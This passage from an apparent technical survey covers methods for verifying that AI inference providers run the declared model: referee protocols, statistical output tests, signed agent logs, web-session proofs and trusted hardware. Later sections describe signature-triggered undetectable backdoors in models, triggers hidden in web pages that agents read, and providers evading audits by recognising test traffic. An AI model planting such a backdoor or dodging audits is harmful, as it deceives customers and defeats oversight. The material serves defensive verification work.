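| Anchuri and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 5.8 ms | 12.4 ms; 3.4 MB to download | One false neuron |
| *Seal, Then Sample*, Llama-2-70B | 1,259 s, plus integer inference | 46.3 s; 4.3 MiB | One false chunk |
| Song, Qwen3-0.6B | 450 s | 8 MiB to download | Errors in less than half of the work |
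| Hidden test tokens, small Llama and Qwen models | 3 tokens, plus private inference | Comparing stored scores | A few skipped tokens |
| Baser and colleagues, LLaMA2 | 0.97% of inference time | 0.12% of inference time | Errors in unchallenged layers |

### Two providers and a referee

A second provider can take over the search for errors. In refereed delegation, developed by Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum, two providers run the same computation and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. The referee always finds the correct result if at least one provider is honest and nobody can break the hash function behind the commitments.

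Take a computation of 16 steps that starts from 1. Each step multiplies the current number by 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 101. Provider A says that the result is 16, and provider B says 54. Both commit to all their intermediate values, and the referee asks for the value halfway through the disputed stretch:

| Referee asks for the value after | Provider A | Provider B | The first disagreement is in |
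|---|---|---|---|
| Step 8 | 97 | 97 | Steps 9–16 |
| Step 12 | 80 | 68 | Steps 9–12 |
| Step 10 | 65 | 65 | Steps 11–12 |
| Step 11 | 94 | 90 | Step 11 |

The providers agree on 65 after step 10 and disagree after step 11. The referee computes step 11 itself and gets 3 × 65 = 195, which leaves 94. Provider A is right, and the referee has done one step out of 16.

Each question halves the disputed stretch, so a dispute over T steps takes about log₂ T questions. In a neural network, a step may use thousands of earlier values instead of just the previous one. Anchuri and colleagues therefore have each provider store every activation together with a hash of all the activations before it. If the two providers' pairs match at some point, the providers agree on everything up to that point. For 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, the weight matrices produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ values, so the referee would ask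 about 35 questions. It would then recompute one value, which takes roughly 10,000 operations for a matrix with 5,120 inputs. The providers open the weights for this step from a commitment, so the referee doesn't have to store the model.

Unlike random sampling, letting two providers dispute finds a single false step with certainty. It also takes far less computation than a proof, because two honest runs take 2T, while a provider with a proof overhead of 50 does 51T. Some blockchain systems, including Arbitrum and Optimism, reduce the computation further by accepting a result unless somebody challenges it. The second run is then optional, but at least one honest party has to be watching. Like a paid verifier, a watcher who earns money only from successful challenges has little reason to replay anything while providers behave well.

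Rounding makes the method harder to use for language models. If two honest providers used different processors, the referee would trace their dispute to the first rounding difference and declare one of them a cheat. Verde, a refereed-delegation system from 2025, addresses this with a library that performs floating-point additions in the same order on every type of processor, so honest runs match bit for bit. Fixing the order can slow inference. If the declared model samples its tokens at random, both providers also need the same seed.

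The main weakness of refereed delegation is that it assumes one party is honest. Song rejects it for closed models because a single company serves them and no independent party can run a second copy. Open models have many providers, but two of them could collude, or both could buy their answers from the same cheaper supplier. Their answers might then match, and the referee would have no dispute to settle.

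## Tests that see only the text

A referee can settle a dispute only if two providers open their computations to it. Most customers have one provider and receive only text. They can still use what statisticians call identity testing, which means collecting many answers, comparing them with answers from the declared model, and deciding whether the differences are too large to be due to chance. The test evaluates a batch of answers, so it can't confirm that any single answer satisfies y = F(W, x, r).

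### How many answers a test needs

Suppose an honest service picks each answer with equal probability from k possible answers. A verifier can count the pairs of identical answers. N answers form about N²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/k, so an honest service produces about N²/(2k) matching pairs.

Any other distribution over the same k answers produces more. Let e be its distance from the honest one, meaning the sum of the differences in probability over all k answers. The expected number of coincidences then rises by a factor of at least 1 + e². The verifier can notice the increase only if it exceeds the random variation in the count, which is about N/√(2k). This requires

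N > √(2k) / e².

Paninski, in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, proved that a test needs on the order of √k/e² answers, and that this many are sufficient.

For a single token from a vocabulary of k = 150,000 and a distance of e = 0.1, √k/e² is about 39,000. Chan, Diakonikolas, Valiant and Valiant showed in 2014 that if the verifier knows the honest distribution only through samples, the best possible test needs a number of samples on the order of the larger of √k/e² and k^(2/3)/e^(4/3). Here the larger is about 61,000. For a complete answer of 50 tokens, k is 150,000⁵⁰, and √k alone exceeds 10¹²⁹.

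These are worst-case bounds, and real answers use only a tiny part of this space. Practical tests therefore compare just a few features of the text, such as how often each word appears in each position. They need far fewer answers but can miss differences that don't affect those features.

If the provider substitutes another model on only a fraction f of requests, the distance shrinks from e to fe, so the verifier needs 1/f² times as many answers, or 10,000 times as many if f is 1%. With random replays, the number of checks grows only in proportion to 1/f, because one failed replay exposes the provider.

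### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao and colleagues compare answers position by position. Their statistic, a form of maximum mean discrepancy, is the average agreement between two reference answers, plus the average agreement between two service answers, minus twice the average agreement between a reference answer and a service answer.

Suppose the declared model answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the substitute gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the declared model agree with probability 0.68, two from the substitute agree with probability 0.5, and an answer from the declared model agrees with one from the substitute with probability 0.5. The statistic is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the provider uses the substitute for only 10% of requests, the statistic falls to 0.0018. Since the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of answers,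 the verifier needs 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution equally well.

Comparing positions separately can also miss differences in which words occur together. Suppose one model answers "red red" or "blue blue" with equal probability, and another answers "red blue" or "blue red" with equal probability. Both use each colour half the time in each position, so the statistic would be zero, although the two models never give the same answer.

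In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 short passages from Wikipedia as prompts and collected ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. They measured the test's power, which is the probability that it flags an altered service. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, median power was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, but the test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every replacement by another model, except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

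An audit of 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024 accepted both full-precision and 16-bit versions of the Llama models as honest. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. The outputs of its Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Together.ai passed every test, even though it disclosed that it quantized models. Percy Liang, a co-author of the audit paper, co-founded Together.ai, and the paper declares this conflict of interest. The results are now mainly of historical interest, and one of the nine companies, Anyscale, had already withdrawn its endpoints by August 2024.

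Cai and colleagues found in 2025 that text classifiers did little better than chance at telling quantized models from the originals. They also found that providers could evade detection by using a substitute model for only some requests, chosen at random.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The verifier runs the declared model 100 times on the same prompt, then sorts all the answers, including the service's, by how high their tokens rank on average among the declared model's predictions for each next token. If the service runs the declared model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in this order. If, over 100 prompts, the service's answers land too often near the top, bottom or middle, this indicates another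 model.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that used another model for anywhere from none to all of their requests, and averaged the test's power over these rates. A test that flagged services at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank test | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
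| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden jailbreaking prompt | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Neither test can reliably detect 8-bit versions, and running one is among the easiest ways to save money. The results also depend on the prompts. The rank test's score for 4-bit Gemma fell from 0.39 to 0.14 when the prompts were programming tasks.

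### Looking for answers the declared model would hardly ever give

The 1/f² growth isn't inevitable. If the substitute sometimes gives answers that the declared model almost never gives, a single such answer is strong evidence. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calls these answers "tells". If a share q of the substitute's answers are tells, the verifier sees at least one with probability 1 − d after

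ln(1/d) / (fq)

requests. With f at 10%, q at one half and d at 1%, this comes to 93 requests. With f at 1% it comes to about 920, twice as many as with exact replay.

It is hard to confirm that honest answers never look like tells. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over 920 requests, fewer than about one honest answer in 18,000 may look like a tell. Confirming such a low rate takes roughly 55,000 reference answers with no tells among them. With fewer reference answers, or when the two models are too similar, the number of requests needed again grows with 1/f².

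The audit in that paper, IRIS, prompts a service for random digits or strings, because models' answers to such requests have characteristic biases. Using real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter, the researchers simulated a provider that substituted another model on 30% of requests. With 80 requests, the audit detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. This average covers only 218 of the 272 pairs of models. The other 54, many of them pairs of close relatives, didn't differ enough for the audit to work well.

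Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for tells in ordinary conversations. The verifier runs the declared model over each returned answer in one parallel pass and computes

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ measures how unlikely the t-th token is under the declared model, Hₜ is the average value of sₜ expected at that point under the same model, and σₜ² is the variance. An answer from the declared model should have a z near zero. Because an unusual temperature shifts the z values of all answers together, the verifier adjusts the assumed temperature until the batch is centered on zero. It then flags the service if too many answers have a z above 3. The limit is five to eight in 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

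The limit comes from running the declared model in 16 to 19 configurations that an honest provider might use, with different temperatures, number formats, default prompts and repetition penalties. On 26 real endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same broad definition of honest service, the rank test and the test of Gao and colleagues never detected the main substitutes at this 10% substitution rate.

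All the authors work for one company, and they compared their own method with adapted versions of its rivals. Detection clearly failed on long answers when the substitute for Qwen3.8-27B was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served by the developer itself. Power was at most 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

### What the tests cost

Let T be the cost of producing one answer of the length used in each test.

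| Test | Answers bought | Verifier's own computation | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | About 250 T | Median 77% if every answer is from an altered model |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | About 10,000 T | 39–64% for 4-bit models, averaged over all rates |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | About 200 T, plus calibration | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, at 10% substitution |
| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | 80 | A small classifier, plus a library of bought answers | Mean 85% on suitable pairs, at 30% substitution |

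The rank test takes the verifier about 100 T per purchased answer, while replaying that answer would take about one T. A customer with the weights of an open model has to do this extra work only because the provider doesn't share its seeds.

All of these tests cost little money. Gao and colleagues paid 14 cents for a Wikipedia audit at the most expensive endpoint and 93 cents for one with longer answers. Generating the rank test's 10,000 reference answers of 30 tokens each would take about 12 minutes on Solberg's engine for Qwen2.5-32B and cost about 50 cents at $2.50 an hour. Mei and colleagues paid less than 16 cents per audit and used two to eight minutes of processor time.

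Rare substitution makes testing expensive. To keep the same power when only 1% of answers are substituted, Gao and colleagues' test would need about 2.5 million answers instead of 250, raising the cost from 14 cents to about $1,400. The test would still not show which answers were substituted.

### When nobody outside has the weights

For a closed model, reference answers must come from an endpoint that the customer already trusts. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the numbers they can just barely recall, collects its references through OpenRouter from one fixed provider per model and turns off automatic switching to other providers. This works for checking resellers, but it can't check the trusted endpoint itself.

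Customers can also compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does this with prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Other prompts are nearly useless at this temperature because the model returns the same token before and after a small change.

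To find suitable prompts, the customer sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. This takes fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services tested. Monitoring then costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints. The method can show that a service has changed since the first measurement, but not that the provider was running the declared model at that time.

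### A difference is not evidence of fraud

In Gao and colleagues' audit, 11 of 31 endpoints failed. Chance can't explain this, because at a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about 0.3 of 31 honest endpoints would fail on average. But an endpoint's outputs can differ for reasons other than a swapped model. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service, the character-by-character test flagged it every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Once they put the space back, the test flagged it only 21% of the time.

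Providers also choose different settings for the same model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* distinguishes 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same open model, and attributes this to quantization and differences in software. Mei and colleagues found that Qwen's developer penalizes repeated words on its own endpoint. When they left such penalties out of their definition of honest service, their test flagged that endpoint in 27% of audits.

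A bug can make even a company's own model fail such a test. According to Chauvin and colleagues, infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *DiFR* describes one fault that stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

Evidence of substitution is stronger when the answers match those of a specific cheaper model. In the audit of resellers by Zhang and colleagues, one endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. An unusual temperature setting or rounding error is a poor explanation for that match. Even so, the reseller's own supplier may have deceived it. Establishing intent takes other evidence, such as contracts, routing records or the provider's response when a customer reports the problem.

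Passing a test proves even less. Zhang and colleagues warn that a pass doesn't show that a service always uses its declared model, because the test covers only the sampled answers. The test also has low power against 8-bit models, so most services that secretly use them would pass.

Some of this ambiguity would disappear if providers published their settings. A test that has to accept 19 configurations as honest needs a higher threshold than one that accepts a single configuration, so it can miss a cheater whose score falls between the two thresholds.

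### Alterations that no affordable set of queries can find

Buying more answers won't reveal every change to a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows how to alter any classifier so that a tester who can query both versions has practically no chance of finding an input on which they differ.

The construction uses digital signatures, strings that only the holder of a secret key can create but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature hidden in small details. If there is one, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it gives the original model's answer. To find a difference, the tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure, but the holder of the secret key can turn almost any input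 into a trigger by changing it slightly. This goes beyond the simple query argument, in which a provider makes an exception for a prompt that the verifier happens not to test.

The theorem is about classifiers, but a signature check placed in front of a language model should work the same way. The theorem does not cover a tester with unlimited computing power. It also doesn't cover a verifier who replays the triggering request with the declared weights, because the replay would give a different answer. The paper's further result, for testers who can inspect the altered weights, covers only certain simple kinds of network, not transformers. A verifier with a commitment to the original weights could detect that the weights had changed.

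The altered model does all of the original's computation plus the signature check, so the theorem does not show that a cheap model can pass for an expensive one. The construction suits sabotage better than cost-cutting. Customers whose prompts contain no trigger get correct answers. The risk is to customers whose prompts include text written by others, such as web pages read by an agent, because an attacker could hide a trigger there.

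### Providers that recognize a test

A provider can more easily avoid detection by sending anything that looks like a test to the declared model and everything else to a cheaper one. Eighty identical requests for random digits are easy to recognize, and so are ten copies of the same Wikipedia prompt. Cai and colleagues include this evasion among their attacks, and sending more test queries does not help against it.

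Zhu and colleagues disguise their tests as normal use by taking prompts from real conversations and sending each one only once. Mei and colleagues' test also needs just one answer per prompt. Customers could go further and apply either test to answers they have already bought for their own purposes, so there would be no separate test traffic to recognize. The provider could still serve the declared model only to customers it expects to check.

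A provider that knows the method has more ways to try to evade it. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested their method against a provider that sends a prompt to the declared model whenever the cheaper model would give an unusual answer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites a demonstration that fine-tuning can give a weaker model the fingerprint of a stronger one. Cai and colleagues instead recommend trusted hardware, which can attest to the software a provider runs, but customers can't use it without the provider's cooperation.

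## Checking a whole agent run: replays, signed records and trusted hardware

The methods above check one answer or a batch of unrelated answers, but an agent's result comes from a chain of model calls and tool calls. The model takes the conversation so far as input and outputs a tool call, such as a web search or a payment. The orchestration code, a program around the model, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The host that runs this code can therefore cheat, as can the model's provider.

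A host could combine genuine answers into a false run, so verifying each answer separately isn't enough. A record of the run has to bind several things together.

| Part of the run | What a cheater could do if the record left it open |
|---|---|
| Model and sampling settings for each call | Use a cheaper model for some calls |
| System prompt | Add an instruction to favour one shop |
| Tool list | Replace the search tool with one that returns chosen results |
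| Input to each call | Present a genuine answer to a different question |
| Result of each tool call | Invent or edit a price |
| Order of steps | Leave out a step, repeat it or restart from an earlier point |

Song's proof design does much of this for multi-turn conversations. The provider commits to its hidden prompts along with the weights. Each turn ends with a hash that covers the request, the response, the hidden history and the previous turn's hash, so nobody can change a turn without changing every later hash. The customer adds a fresh random number to each request, which stops the provider from sending an old response with its old proof. The customer must also keep the latest hash, or the provider could go back to an earlier turn and continue from there.

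### One pass instead of fifty

Suppose an agent makes 50 model calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. A verifier who processes every call's context afresh has to handle

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens.

But the final transcript has only 100,000 tokens, and one pass over it checks all 50 calls. Tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so the model's scores for the seventh answer are the same in the full transcript as they were during the seventh call, apart from rounding. For Qwen2.5-32B, attention roughly doubles the work at this length. The single pass takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, and 50 separate passes take about 2.8 × 10¹⁷, or 21 times as many.

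The provider can make the same saving by keeping each call's attention keys and values for the next call. An honest run with this caching also takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, so the single pass avoids repeated work but isn't sub-linear in T. The single pass still finishes sooner than the original run because it processes tokens in parallel, as a parallel replay of one answer does.

Checking a random sample of calls saves less computation than the sample's size suggests, because replaying a call means processing its whole context, which averages 51,000 tokens, just over half the transcript. Replaying five of the 50 calls would also miss a single false call 90% of the time, and one false call can misdirect the rest of the run. If the verifier checks all 50 calls, an honest run would fail at least one check 39% of the time, assuming a 1% false-alarm rate per call and independent errors.

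The single pass works only if each call's context is an exact prefix of the final transcript. Agents with long tasks often replace older text with a summary. If an agent does this once, halfway through, the verifier needs two passes of about 52,000 tokens each, which is hardly more work than before. But if the orchestration code changes something near the beginning before every call, such as the current time in the system prompt, the calls no longer share much of a prefix and the verifier must again process about 2.55 million tokens. The provider's cache fails for the same reason, so T rises too.

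The verifier also needs the hidden reasoning to check an answer. If the provider removes the reasoning from each call before the next one, the final transcript doesn't contain it, so the verifier has to process each piece as a side branch.

When an agent uses several models, the verifier needs each model's weights and a separate pass over everything that model read, so two models taking turns on the same conversation would need two passes. Song's first version doesn't cover text from other models, such as summaries, but a separate commitment for each model could cover it.

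Full cryptographic proofs have not yet reached this length. Sable ran out of memory at 32,000 tokens.

### Why a verifier can't rerun the tools

Some tools are easy to rerun because they give the same result every time, such as a calculator or a search in a stored copy of a database. But websites and prices change, and rerunning many actions would repeat their effects, such as charging a customer twice for the same payment.

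The verifier therefore has to use the recorded tool results as inputs. If the record contains a laptop price of $900, a replay can confirm that the declared model would have decided to buy at that price, but not that the shop quoted it.

A signed log can at least stop anyone from changing a recorded price later. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system in which a gateway must approve every action and a recorder signs an entry for it, which includes the hash of the previous entry. The log also fixes the model version, tool descriptions, random seeds and captured tool results, and replays read these results instead of contacting the live service. In a prototype on one machine, the system added 4.4% to the time of a batch of concurrent runs, and a log of eight entries compressed to about 1.1 KB.

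The guarantee holds only if the gateway and recorder are honest and no action bypasses them. Rhodes and Kang, of the company AlphaBitCore, reduce the risk of a bypass by giving the passwords for outside services to only one component. But a signature can't stop the recorder from entering a false price. Song similarly objects that signed receipts are statements by the party the customer suspects. A log is more convincing if an independent party keeps it or if each tool's operator signs its own results.

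### Proofs of web sessions

Most web services don't sign their responses in a way that outsiders can verify. HTTPS, the protocol that protects web traffic, encrypts messages with keys that the server and client share. The client can use those keys to fabricate a response after the session, so a saved recording doesn't prove to anyone else what the server sent.

A web-session proof solves this by adding a notary. The host and the notary act together as the client, and neither can complete the connection alone. Only the host can read the messages, but the notary signs a commitment to them. The host can then show a verifier selected parts of the messages and keep others, such as its password for the service, private.

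In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) build a system that uses such proofs to check agents. Each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools, the web address of each service, hashes of the code that writes requests and reads responses, and the method for verifying each part. The agent's name is a hash of this document. The verifier checks that each response came from the listed address, and that the request and response fit the declared code.

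The measurements below, in seconds, compare direct calls, calls through a notary, and calls through a proxy that runs in a secure enclave and signs the traffic.

| Model | Direct | Enclave proxy | Notary, first call | Notary, 32nd call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
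| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically below threefold. This fits a complete session with Claude Haiku 4.5, in which 32 notarized calls took 136 seconds and 32 direct calls took about 58. But by the 32nd call, notarized calls took more than three times as long as direct ones for four of the five models. The delay grows because each request sends the whole conversation again, and the notary's work depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model.

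The tests used short messages, with 500 bytes per request and 1 KB per response. In the example run, each call adds 2,000 tokens, or roughly 8 KB of text. Grigor and colleagues' own notaries allowed 64 KB per session in each direction, so the conversation would exceed their limit after about eight calls. Longer runs would need larger sessions or regular summaries.

VET protects against a dishonest host. It assumes that the outside services behave as described and don't collude with the host, so it doesn't verify the model name in the identity document. A provider that secretly serves a smaller model from its official address would still produce valid web-session proofs. The proofs would be more useful against a reseller that claims to pass on an official service's answers but gets them elsewhere.

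A host could also present old proofs, because nothing in them shows that they are recent. Or it could run the agent ten times and publish only the result it prefers.

Grigor and colleagues tested the system with a trading agent that uses the enclave proxy for public market data and the notary for model calls. A cheater who can defeat either part can defeat the combination, so anyone who checks a trade has to trust both the notary and the maker of the proxy's chip.

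### Proving the agent's own code

In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a zero-knowledge virtual machine to prove that the host ran the declared orchestration code. This kind of virtual machine executes an ordinary program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. The agent's identity combines hashes of its code and configuration with an identifier for its user. The system also proves the face-recognition step that ties the run to that user. Each new proof includes a check of the previous one, so the host can't reorder or remove steps.

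On an Apple M1 computer, each step of the program took 9 to 19 milliseconds to run but 15 to 40 seconds to prove, roughly 2,000 times as long. Verification took 14 to 93 milliseconds. The tests covered only three turns of conversation, and the proof grew by about 250 KB per turn. If that continued for 50 turns, the proof would reach about 13 MB and take over half an hour to produce.

These proofs don't cover the model's computation either. Answers from the model and the tools enter the virtual machine as data from web sessions. Lin and colleagues check the server's certificate, the session key and the tag that protects each message from changes. But a host that knows the session key can compute a valid tag for any text, so the system still needs a notary or another outside party to prevent this.

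A genuine tool result can also be false or misleading. A price feed may contain a mistake, and a web page may contain instructions meant to mislead the agent. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs. Rhodes and Kang use a gateway to limit what a misled agent is allowed to do, but they don't prevent misleading instructions from reaching the model.

### What trusted hardware signs

Secure enclaves like Slalom's are one kind of trusted execution environment, which prevents the machine's operator from reading or changing its contents. Intel's TDX protects a whole virtual machine this way, and Nvidia's confidential mode extends the protection to its graphics processors. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about what is running.

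At start-up, the processor computes a hash of the software in the protected area and signs it with a key that the chip maker has certified. The graphics processor signs a separate report on its own configuration. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the hash with that of software it has reason to trust.

The start-up signature doesn't cover the answer and may not cover the weights. To link each answer to the declared weights, the attested software has to hash the weights it loads, compare the hash with the provider's commitment, and sign each answer together with its request. Someone also has to inspect this software. Cai and colleagues conclude that the inference software should be open source and that customers need a way to verify the hash of the weights.

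This arrangement suits agents because the orchestration code can run in the same kind of protected area and keep the log there, while hidden prompts and reasoning stay private. The provider can also serve its ordinary floating-point model instead of an integer version. But attestation doesn't show that the agent did what its user wanted. Rhodes and Kang point out that attested software can still take a series of unauthorized actions.

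### What confidential inference costs

Trusted hardware adds far less work for the provider than a cryptographic proof does. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 and lost 15% of throughput with one request at a time, but 3% with 64 at a time. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) report losses of 4% to 8% on the same type of processor. These losses shrink as batches and inputs grow.

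Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses. Throughput was 15% lower than in ordinary serving for Mistral-7B and 17% lower for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower, confidential speed. The first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive.

Much of the variation seems to come from software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured performance losses of 1% to 3% on newer B200 processors with well-chosen settings, but 30% to 40% with some standard ones. The arithmetic runs at full speed, and the delay comes from encrypting data and commands sent to and between the graphics processors. In one synthetic test, the software sent about 181 commands per token step, and confidential mode made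 each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the commands, confidential mode made the step only 4% longer. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same data-transfer bottleneck on the H200.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. They measured only speed and didn't test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

### Attacks on the hardware

Cai and colleagues say attestation replaces trust in the provider's honesty with trust in the hardware maker's integrity. The verifier has to trust the maker's signing keys, firmware and protection against leaks. Song adds that the method works only on particular processors, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

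Published attacks show that this trust can fail. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, let someone with physical access to a server extract secrets from its protected memory. Fixing this requires changing the processor's memory encryption hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists both attacks as papers at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

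Some attacks on trusted hardware don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret for attestation from AMD's older Milan server processors. An attacker with such a secret could sign false statements about what a machine is running. The paper also notes that AMD has introduced mitigations for some attacks on memory.

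Designs for trusted hardware often exclude physical attacks from their threat models. *PAL*M* (2026), which extends attestation to properties of generative models, explicitly excludes them. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that threat models should include physical access.

*TEE Anchor* points out that well-guarded data centres make physical attacks harder. That helps against outsiders, but in inference verification the suspect is the provider, who may own the data centre. A provider that rents its machines from a cloud company would need that company's help with a physical attack, or would have to attack through software.

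### An assumption in place of computation

The lower bounds on checking apply to a verifier who has only the output and no reason to trust its source. Attestation from trusted hardware gives the verifier a source to trust, as an auditor's signature would, so the bounds no longer apply. The machine still does all the work of running the model, but the verifier checks only a few signatures and hashes, however large T and N are.

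Short cryptographic proofs also rest on an assumption, but in Kilian's protocol it concerns a public hash function that anyone can test for weaknesses. Extracting one secret from one chip may be enough to forge an attestation. The attacker can then sign false statements with almost no effort, and the verifier cannot detect them from the signature. Nobody can calculate a soundness error for attestation, because the risk of forgery depends on the chip's design, the people who handle its keys and whoever has access to the building.
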